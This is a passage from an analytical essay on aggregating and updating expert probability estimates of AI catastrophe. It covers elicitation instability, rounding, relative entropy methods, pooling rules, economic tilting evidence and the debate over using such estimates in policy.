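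Comparing forecasts with outcomes would settle the matter for questions like this one, and LEAP can do that as its questions resolve. The same comparison isn't possible for AI catastrophe. Kahn's correlation is conditional on the outcome, so estimating it properly would take many cases in which a catastrophe happened and many in which it didn't. An analyst could borrow a correlation from the short-term questions, but it would probably be too low. Experts forecasting electricity use or drug sales can draw on separate sources of data, while forecasts of catastrophe rest on a fairly small set of arguments that most of the experts have read.

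## What happens when the elicited numbers are themselves uncertain?

An expert who says 5% today might say 2% or 10% next week, or if the question were worded differently, but an exact moment constraint does not allow for this variation. A shift of about one percentage point would hardly matter, but answers about very unlikely events can shift much more.

### How far the answers move

The most extreme case comes from a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran as part of its 2022 tournament project. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to human extinction by 2100 and 2% to extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and death by lightning (1 in 300,000), then asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Both medians fell by a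 factor of more than half a million, to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples that people saw first. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which change mattered more. One suggested separating their effects by showing rare events with percentages and common events with odds.

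A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants than on the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to switching between odds and percentages. That seems right, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If the percentage format raised experts' odds only tenfold, an expert who reports 5% in that format would otherwise have said about 0.5%.

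Estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable in general. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. (XPT is the institute's abbreviation for the tournament.) If so, asking someone about AI catastrophe affects the answer.

Wording also affects researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median answer of 5%. A question about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The timing questions produced an even stranger gap. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of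 outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but didn't reach a 50% chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2116.

Individuals can be inconsistent too. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled people who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050. No distribution can match both probabilities, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

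A person's number may also partly reflect how they use the probability scale. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some of them may believe that civilisation is fragile, and others may be more comfortable with large numbers, but we can't distinguish these explanations from the estimates alone.

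### Rounding, zeros and "50%"

Most people round the probabilities they report. If someone rounds to whole percentages, "1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. If they round to the nearest five, "5%" could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. In both cases the highest possible value is three times the lowest.

Rounding down to zero is worse, because minimum relative entropy updating never raises a probability of zero. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 0.4% but answers in whole percentages and says "0%". An analyst with a prior of 3% who matches this answer exactly ends up at zero, and no later expert can change that. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's individual forecasts, leaves out answers of exactly zero as nonsensical. The lowest answer it keeps for extinction from AI by 2100 works out at about one in 100 billion, which further evidence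 could in principle still raise.

Some people also say "50%" when they mean they have no idea. The earlier analyst, who starts with equal weight on chances of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, can match a mean of 50% only by putting all the weight on the highest value. One person's admission of ignorance would therefore make the analyst certain that the chance is 50%. An interviewer can prevent this by offering "don't know" as a separate answer, or by asking anyone who says 50% what they meant.

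### A vote share reported as a probability

Sometimes experts' answers are sound but are later misreported. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of its panellists would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match to reality, so the 23% was a predicted share of panellists. The institute behind the survey corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error in November 2025.

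*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) explains why we can't turn the vote share back into a probability. If one expert is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure of it, both answer 30%.

An expert could be certain that 2030 will look like the middle scenario but expect 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid. This expert would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. This expert's mean vote share for the rapid scenario is also 23%, but the most likely share is zero, so the answer depends on which of the two they report.

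The mistake matters because combining conditional estimates requires a probability for each scenario. LEAP's later median estimates of catastrophe were 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. Treating 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and everything else as slow, gives a 3.8% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. If the real probability of rapid progress were 5%, the result would be 2.4%. None of the repairs below would detect this error, since they all assume that the elicited number estimates the intended probability.

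### Bounds

The simplest fix is to replace the exact number with a range, which Tallman and West call relaxed entropic tilting. For a single quantity, a prior mean inside the range doesn't change, and one outside it moves only to the nearest end, a drawback Friedman pointed out.

The analyst with four equally weighted chances has a prior mean of 15.3%. Suppose an expert says 5% but would accept anything from 1% to 20%. The prior mean is already in that range, so the analyst stays at 15.3%. The optimist, whose prior mean is 1.7%, doesn't move either, so the expert's best guess of 5% affects neither of them.

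With several lower bounds, matching every bound exactly may not give the closest distribution that satisfies them if the quantities are correlated. Tallman and West state that it does if all the bounds lie above the prior means, but the earlier example of two normal quantities with a correlation of 0.8 is a counterexample when the targets of 1 and 0.5 are treated as lower bounds. Matching both exactly gives a relative entropy of 0.625. Raising only the first mean to 1, and letting the second follow it up to 0.8, also satisfies both bounds and gives a relative entropy of only 0.5. The negative multiplier on the second quantity in the exact solution shows that letting its mean rise above the lower bound would reduce the relative entropy.

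To use this repair, an interviewer has to ask the expert for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider defensible. A 90% range isn't quite equivalent, because the expert expects the right value to fall outside it one time in ten, which bounds rule out. Bounds work best for rounding, where we know the limits fairly well. If "5%" means 2.5% to 7.5%, the first analyst ends up at 7.5% and the optimist at 2.5%.

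### Constraints that hold approximately

Another option is to treat the expert's number as a target that the distribution is allowed to miss. The economists Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) argue in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that exact constraints overdetermine a problem, and that statisticians commonly allow some tolerance. They fix the average squared residual at s², where a residual is the difference between a possible state and the model's prediction, and s is the tolerance.

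For the analyst with four possible chances, the residual is c − 0.05, where c is the chance of catastrophe. The solution multiplies each prior weight by

exp(−(c − 0.05)² / σ²)

and rescales, with σ chosen to produce the required tolerance. The weights then depend on s as follows:

| Tolerance s | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 27.0% | 27.1% | 27.0% | 18.9% | 12.4% |
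| 10 points | 32.0% | 32.2% | 31.9% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 5 points | 33.1% | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| 4 points | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Tightening the tolerance moves the answer past 5%, because the constraint limits how far the chance itself can be from 5% and doesn't fix its mean. Since 1% is four points away and 10% is five, the tightest possible tolerance puts all the probability on 1%. An analyst who wants the mean to be close to 5% should penalise misses in the mean instead, as in the earlier repairs for contradictory experts.

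A very loose tolerance causes a different problem. The prior's typical residual is about 23 points, so requiring a residual of 30 would push weight towards the 50% value. It therefore makes sense to treat s as a maximum.

When the tolerance is unknown, Foley and Scharfenaker assign it a prior too. In a simple version of this, an analyst who thinks tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 points are equally plausible can average the three results and get 7.2%. In most applications, data would then show which tolerances fit better, but there are no data on AI catastrophes, so the analyst is left with the initial guess.

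When the elicited numbers are uncertain, experts can also be asked how far off they expect their estimates to be. For small probabilities, it is better to ask for this error as a factor than in percentage points, because an estimate of 5% could easily be ten times too high even though it can't be ten points too high.

### A random constraint

*Bayesian revision of a prior given prior-data conflict* (Bickel, 2015) handles uncertainty about the constraint itself. The analyst lists several possible constraints, gives each a probability, updates the prior separately under each, and averages the resulting distributions using those probabilities as weights.

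Bickel derives this from the counting argument for relative entropy. He imagines an unlimited sequence of draws from the prior and conditions on their proportions meeting the constraint. Nobody has to observe these draws, which are only a mathematical device. His main theorem requires constraints with some width, so an exact number should be read as a very narrow range around it.

Suppose the expert says 5% but might equally have said 1% or 20%. The first analyst can now treat the report in three ways:

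| Chance of catastrophe | Bounds of 1% and 20% (same as prior) | Exact constraint at 5% | Average over 1%, 5% and 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 25% | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| 1% | 25% | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| 10% | 25% | 24.0% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 15.3% | 5% | 8.7% |

The 8.7% is the average of 1%, 5% and 20%, because each separate update matches its own number exactly. The optimist would also get 8.7%, compared with 1.7% when using bounds. So the prior has no effect on the probability of catastrophe under the random constraint, but determines it completely under the bounds.

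The average is well above 5% even though the three numbers (1%, 5% and 20%) are nearly evenly spaced in log odds, because 20% is 15 percentage points above 5% and 1% is only four below it. Uncertainty that is symmetric in log odds therefore raises the mean of a small probability. This makes sense if the uncertainty is about the risk itself, but it is less clear that an analyst should raise their estimate of the risk because a survey question was badly worded.

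The problem is clearer when the analyst's prior mean is already 5%. An exact report of 5% then leaves the probability unchanged, but a vague report of 5% raises it to 8.7%. Bickel himself wants an updating method to keep the prior when it already satisfies what the analyst has learned. Each of the three updates has this property, but their average doesn't, because the prior conflicts with two of the constraints.

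Nested ranges avoid this and are closer to Bickel's worked examples. Suppose the expert gives a 50% range of 3% to 8% and a 90% range of 1% to 20%. An analyst at 5% satisfies both and keeps that estimate. The first analyst moves to 8% under the narrow range and stays at 15.3% under the wide one, so weighting the ranges equally gives 11.6%. Using several ranges also removes the abrupt cutoff of a single range. In one of Bickel's examples, a prior fails a test of fit to the data at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. An analyst with a fixed threshold would have to either keep the prior or replace it, while a random threshold produces a mixture of the prior and its replacement.

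An interviewer could ask an expert for alternative numbers and how plausible each is, or for ranges at two or three levels of confidence. The ranges are easier to give, since most people have never thought about what else they might have said.

According to Bickel, Jaynes rejected this kind of averaging in 1989 for the special case where the uncertain quantity is the target value, while Cheeseman and Stutz recommended it.

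### Modelling the error in the report

The phrase "might equally have said 1% or 20%" is ambiguous. It could mean that an expert whose settled opinion is 5% sometimes says 1% or 20%. For the random constraint, we need the probability of each settled opinion (1%, 5% or 20%) given that the expert said 5%. To calculate this from the probability of each answer given the settled opinion, we need Bayes' theorem and a prior over the expert's opinions.

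Suppose an expert has a one-third chance of saying "5%" whichever of the three opinions they hold. The report then tells the analyst nothing about which opinion it is. If all three seemed equally likely beforehand, and the analyst would adopt the expert's settled opinion, the answer is 8.7%. But if the analyst thought that experts in this field hold the three opinions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the answer is

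0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.1%

If we average over the possible constraints with equal weights, we assume that high and low opinions are equally common among experts. This is a substantial assumption, and it's easy to make without noticing.

A fuller model links the report directly to the chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier example where Bayes' theorem gave the first analyst 9.5%. The analyst can use a formula to calculate how likely a 5% report is under each possible chance, instead of guessing each likelihood separately. For example, the log odds of the reported number might equal the log odds of the true chance plus a normally distributed error, which covers both the expert's mistakes about the world and the noise in how they answer.

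With an error whose standard deviation is 1.3, about the spread between 1%, 5% and 20% in log odds, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by nearly four. Doubling the standard deviation to 2.6 raises that factor to about 13. The results for both analysts are:

| Standard deviation of the error | First analyst | Optimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| 2.6 | 14.1% | 2.8% |
| No report | 15.3% | 1.7% |

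As the error grows, each analyst moves back towards their own prior, as they should when a report is less reliable. Neither an exact constraint nor an average over exact constraints does this. The first analyst stays above 5% even with the smaller error, partly because the prior has no value between 1% and 10%, and 10% is closer to the report in log odds. A prior with more possible values would reduce this effect.

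The size of the error is hard to estimate. Asking the same expert twice, some weeks apart, reveals part of it. If the two errors are independent, the typical difference between the answers is √2 times the standard deviation of the error. Answers that typically differ by a factor of three in odds would imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 in log-odds. This estimate is probably too low, because people may remember their first answer.

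Asking an expert the same question twice doesn't reveal a bias that affects both answers. An interviewer could randomly assign half the experts to answer in percentages and half in odds, with the same examples for everyone. The difference between the groups would show the size of the effect of the format, though not which format is closer to the truth. A bias like this also adds to the correlation between experts, so averaging over a larger panel doesn't remove it.

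We can detect the third part of the error, the expert's own mistakes about the world, only by comparing estimates with outcomes. Short-term questions can supply some outcomes, but an expert who is accurate about next year's AI benchmarks may not be accurate about extinction. Bickel offers his approach partly for decision makers who don't have time to build a model of the experts' reports. For AI catastrophe, missing data is a bigger obstacle than lack of time, and even an analyst who builds the full model will have to guess the size of this part of the error. It would be sensible to try several values, as the table does, and report how much the answer changes.

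## How does the method compare with simpler rules and with reporting a range?

Economics is the best place to look for evidence that minimum relative entropy updating improves forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe. Economists have used the method for more than twenty years, under the name of entropic tilting, and they can check a forecast of unemployment within months.

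### Tilting economic forecasts

In *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy*, Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman (2002) started from a model that predicts each economic variable from the recent values of all of them. They drew 10,000 possible outcomes from the model and reweighted them to meet a constraint. In one example, the constraint came from the futures market for the federal funds rate, the main US policy interest rate. In two others, and in the example in the 2005 journal version, it came from economic theory.

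The study found that the size of the change was a poor guide to whether it improved accuracy. Large changes to the model's forecasts sometimes came with better accuracy and sometimes didn't. So an analyst can't treat a small relative entropy as a sign that the expert's number is right.

Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo (2014), in *Using Entropic Tilting to Combine BVAR Forecasts with External Nowcasts*, ran a test that is closer to using a panel of experts. Their model forecast US growth, inflation, unemployment and the three-month Treasury bill rate for the current quarter and the next four. They tilted its forecasts so that the current quarter matched either a survey of professional forecasters or a specialised short-term model. Over 100 quarters, from 1988 to 2013, tilting consistently improved both the central forecasts and the full distributions. Constraining the variance as well as the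 mean made the distributions slightly more accurate still. For growth the gains tended to fade at longer horizons, but for unemployment and interest rates they lasted all five quarters. (The journal version of 2017 reports the same overall findings.)

A formula in the paper by Robertson and colleagues helps to explain this pattern. If two quantities have a joint normal distribution, and a constraint moves the mean of the first by d, the mean of the second moves by

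d × covariance / variance of the first

Suppose this quarter's forecast and next quarter's have the same variance. Unemployment changes slowly, so their correlation might be 0.9, and lowering this quarter's forecast by 0.5 points lowers next quarter's by 0.45 points. For growth, the correlation might be 0.2, and the same change lowers next quarter's forecast by only 0.1 points. The effect on the spread differs even more. Halving this quarter's standard deviation reduces next quarter's by 37% for unemployment, but by less than 2% for growth.

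Ganics and Odendahl (2019), in *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, also report significant improvements, using the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. The survey gives expectations one and two years ahead, so they jointly constrained the possible paths over several quarters.

These good results depend on data that an analyst of AI catastrophe doesn't have. The correlations that carry information from one quarter to the next come from data going back to 1955. An analyst who tilts a joint distribution over AI progress and catastrophe has to guess the equivalent correlation. The survey also has a track record, and Krueger and colleagues used the errors in its previous 20 forecasts to set the variance constraint. Even in economics the choice of target mattered, since the survey was better for growth and inflation while the short-term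 models were better for unemployment and the Treasury bill rate.

Krueger and colleagues used the median of the forecasters' answers as their target, which settled any disagreement before the tilting began. Their results are evidence that tilting adjusts the rest of a forecast sensibly when the target is good, but not that it can find a good target when experts disagree by a factor of a hundred.

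### The record of simpler rules

There are many more data on which average to use. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää and colleagues, 2014) compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric pool had better Brier scores than either the linear pool or the median. Extremising the geometric pool, which here means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one, improved the scores further. Extremising can help because each forecaster has only part of the evidence.

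Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus show the same pattern, though the differences are small. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.138 for the linear pool, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric pool. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the linear pool's score to 0.122, a larger improvement than switching to the median or the geometric pool.

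Extremising did less well there. Raising the odds to the power 2.5 made the geometric pool slightly worse on the Brier score and clearly worse on the logarithmic score. A power of 1.5 did better than no extremising on a set of recent questions, but it was chosen after the outcomes of those questions were known. Metaculus forecasters were badly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a power that suits one period can easily be too high for the next.

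Underconfidence may also explain part of the geometric pool's success. The geometric pool averages log odds, which usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, so it already does some extremising. When both pools used their best power on the Metaculus questions, their Brier scores were the same, and the geometric pool did better only on the logarithmic score.

I would expect none of this to transfer cleanly to very small probabilities.

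If everyone on a panel answers between 10% and 90%, the linear and geometric pools typically differ by no more than three percentage points. When answers run from about 1% to 99%, the gap can reach 18 points. A rule can therefore perform well on everyday questions without being tested on the cases where the choice of rule matters most.

The closest thing to a track record for people who forecast AI catastrophe is the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters and experts roughly tied on the 38 near-term questions scored by September 2025. Even a clear win would have been little evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same except that they give 1% whenever the true probability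 is lower. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a hundred million events before the first forecaster is 95% likely to have the higher logarithmic score, and about a trillion events under the Brier score.

Far fewer questions are enough if both people forecast the same events, because their scores then differ only on events below 1%. On those events, the better forecaster's logarithmic score is better by an average of 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.05. It would take about 1,000 such questions, or 100,000 if the questions cover the whole range of probabilities, which is still far more than 38.

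### What the probability is for

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to making the geometric pool the default, because people often want a probability to calculate an expected value. Suppose we can have a prize worth 10 for certain, or a chance at one worth 500. One expert puts the chance at 10% and another at 0.1%. The linear pool gives 5.05%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and we should take it. The geometric pool gives 1%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and we shouldn't. If the second expert's estimate falls to one in a billion, the linear pool hardly changes, but the geometric pool falls to about one in 95,000. Ord finds it absurd that one expert's extremely low estimate could make us turn down a chance at an enormous prize when another expert puts that chance at 10%.

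The example is persuasive if one of the two experts is right and we don't know which, because the linear pool is then the correct probability. The pool isn't correct if each expert has seen different evidence about the same risk, even if the number is used in an expected-value calculation. Ord's objection is really about where the experts' numbers come from.

Another of his examples shows that a single probability may not be enough. Two experts put the chance that an institution fails in any given year at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifespans of 10 years and 1,000 years. If we think either could be right, the expected lifespan is the average, 505 years. The linear pool of the yearly probabilities implies about 20 years, and the geometric pool about 96. To get 505, we have to calculate the lifespan for each estimate before averaging. A second-order distribution lets us do this because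 it keeps both estimates, which is a reason to apply minimum relative entropy to such a distribution instead of reducing the experts' estimates to one number at the start.

### Guarantees for the worst case

Without a track record, we could choose the rule with the smallest worst-case error. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measure a rule's regret, which is the average squared difference between its answer and the answer of someone who knows everything about how two experts got their information. If the experts' signals are conditionally independent given an underlying state, simple averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625. Adding the experts' log odds and multiplying the total by 0.585 reduces this to 0.0255, and they prove that no rule can get below 0.0234.

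For experts at 1% and 20%, this rule gives 2.9%, compared with 4.8% for the geometric pool. It raises the geometric pool's odds to the power 1.17, so it extremises slightly. The guarantee isn't much use for a rare event, though, because a regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points, and the worst case that produces it has an average risk of 66%. If we assume nothing about how the experts' information is related, no rule has a worst-case regret below 0.25, which we could achieve by always answering 50%.

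Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study larger panels. They assume, roughly, that an expert's information adds less the more we already have from the others. They score each rule by how much it reduces the prior's expected squared error, as a percentage of the reduction possible for someone who knew all the experts' information. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20%, and averaging guarantees 33.6%. No rule that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 36%. An analyst who also knows the experts' shared prior can guarantee 41.2% by moving the average further from that prior.

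For AI catastrophe, moving an estimate away from the prior can mean moving it towards 50%. Suppose a panel's average is 13.2% and we increase its distance from the prior by half. The estimate rises to 19.3% if the prior is 1%, but falls to 9.8% if the prior is 20%. Extremising away from 50% lowers the estimate in either case, so an analyst who does this without considering the prior may move the estimate in the wrong direction.

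### One panel, several answers

In this example, five experts put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The table shows each rule's result and how it changes if either the lowest or the highest estimate becomes more extreme. The penalty rule uses a prior of 3% and gives every expert a penalty weight of one.

| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer becomes 0.001% | Highest answer becomes 90% |
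| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric pool | 3.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Geometric pool, odds to the power 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Minimum relative entropy, matching the linear pool | 13.2% | 13.2% | 21.2% |
| Minimum relative entropy with penalties | 3.4% | 1.6% | 4.8% |

The answers for the original panel differ by a factor of nearly 20. Minimum relative entropy doesn't help choose among them, because it returns whichever average the analyst imposes. With relative entropy penalties, it becomes a geometric pool that includes the prior as a sixth expert.

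The person who said 50% contributes 10 of the linear pool's 13.2 percentage points. The geometric pool is more sensitive to the sceptic. The median ignores both changes, which protects it from careless extreme answers but also discards any real knowledge behind them. The median seems the safest of these rules for a panel whose members may have misread the question or typed an extra zero, but its stability doesn't make it accurate.

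The choice of average has an even larger effect on the rest of the distribution. For the analyst who gives equal prior weight to chances of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, matching the linear pool leaves 20.7% of the weight on the 50% value, matching the median leaves 4.4%, and matching the geometric pool leaves 1.8%. The linear and geometric pools differ by a factor of about four in the probability of catastrophe, but by a factor of more than eleven in the weight on the worst value.

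### Keeping every distribution that fits

An analyst could keep every distribution that meets the constraints rather than choose one. For the expert who expected 100 million deaths, the analyst would report a probability of extinction from zero to 1.25% instead of 1.1%.

The range can be too wide to use. If an expert gives a 5% probability of catastrophe and nothing else, the probability of rapid AI progress could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the experts contradict each other, no set of probabilities fits all their answers, so there is no range to report.

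*Belief Aggregation Under Costly Information* (Mudekereza, 2026) starts from a set of acceptable distributions for each person and keeps only those that everyone accepts. Suppose one expert says 1%, another says 20%, and each accepts any probability whose relative entropy to their own is at most 0.1. The first accepts values up to 8.1% and the second accepts values down to 4.6%, so both accept anything from 4.6% to 8.1%. At a limit of about 0.071 they share only a single value, 6.6%, and at any lower limit they share none. If we measure relative entropy in the other direction, the single shared value is 8.8%.

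Mudekereza argues that the right measure depends on how people acquired their information, and that choosing the wrong one can reverse the ranking of two policies. For AI experts, we would also have to choose the limit, which nobody has asked them about. When the sets don't overlap, we could leave out the people whose sets conflict with the others, or keep everyone's opinions and all mixtures of them. For the five-expert panel, the second option gives a range from 0.1% to 50%.

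### Belief and Plausibility

A range of probabilities doesn't distinguish an expert who has good evidence of a 15% risk from one who has hardly any evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting two other numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an event, and *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a die. We have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Our Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because we know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could also have stars. If asked for a single probability, we might reasonably say 1/3, the proportion of stars on the sides we have seen.

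For an expert, the analyst divides a total of one between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn applies this to two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The result depends on what we do with the remaining 85% and 80%:

| Treatment of the remainder | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
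| All evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pool | 0.052 | 0.75 |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it accumulates to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the next two rows, the experts partly conflict, and the combinations where one has evidence for catastrophe and the other has evidence against it have a total weight of 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts this weight as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence, whereas the logarithmic pool is for experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted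 it differently.

Belief therefore ranges from 0.03 to 0.32 for the same two experts. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. The approach also has a hidden prior. Dempster's 0.042 is what Bayes' theorem gives for two independent experts who both started at 50%. If they had instead started at 1%, their answers of 15% and 20% would both be evidence for catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 81%.

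The extra questions are the more useful part of the proposal. Lohn recommends asking experts separately about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and the strength of the evidence against it, which could show what a disagreement is about. In Lohn's example, a sceptical group says 0.1% and a concerned group says 25%, yet both have a Belief of 0.0005. They agree about the evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptics think they have much more evidence against it. A single probability from each group would not show this, and neither would any average of the two.

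### Should these numbers inform policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use probabilities of AI extinction, whether they come from one person or a panel. They see three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing similar enough has happened. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as scientists do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on judgment, but we can't check anyone's judgment about events this rare.

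They doubt that aggregation helps, because forecasters may share biases. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They also argue that forecasters have an incentive to guess too high, since the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens.

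That last argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting about 5%. This is near the top of the range, but it is their honest probability because it is the mean of their second-order distribution. The argument about selection is stronger, and it applies to every pooling rule in this section.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that doesn't depend on how accurate the estimates are. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's unexplained number doesn't provide one. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the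 risk.

In a comment below the essay, a reader replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader adds that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

A decision also implies some view of the probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure has downsides that we judge to be as bad as a million deaths, and would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by a tenth. It is worth adopting if that chance is above 1%. A government that rejects it because the downsides outweigh the benefit is acting as if the chance is below 1%. On the five-expert panel, the linear pool, the median and the geometric pool all give a chance above 1%, so the measure is worth adopting whichever one the government uses. If the downsides were ten times as bad, the threshold would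 be 10%, and only the linear pool gives a chance above that.

Requiring a policy to do well under every estimate doesn't avoid this problem. The cheaper measure isn't worth its cost at the sceptic's 0.1%, but it clearly is at 5%. The panel's full range therefore supports neither adopting nor rejecting it, and the government carries on as before by default. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this is the right outcome, since they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That position is defensible, but it gives the low estimates more weight than the high ones.

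Another reader points out that a policy decision requires an estimate of what the policy would change. An expert's 5% presumably already includes a guess about how much safety work companies and governments will do. If the expert expects strict regulation, the 5% could be low because of the measures under discussion, so it would be a mistake to use it to argue against them. To evaluate a measure, the analyst needs each expert's probability with the measure and without it. No averaging rule can recover the difference if the experts gave only overall probabilities.
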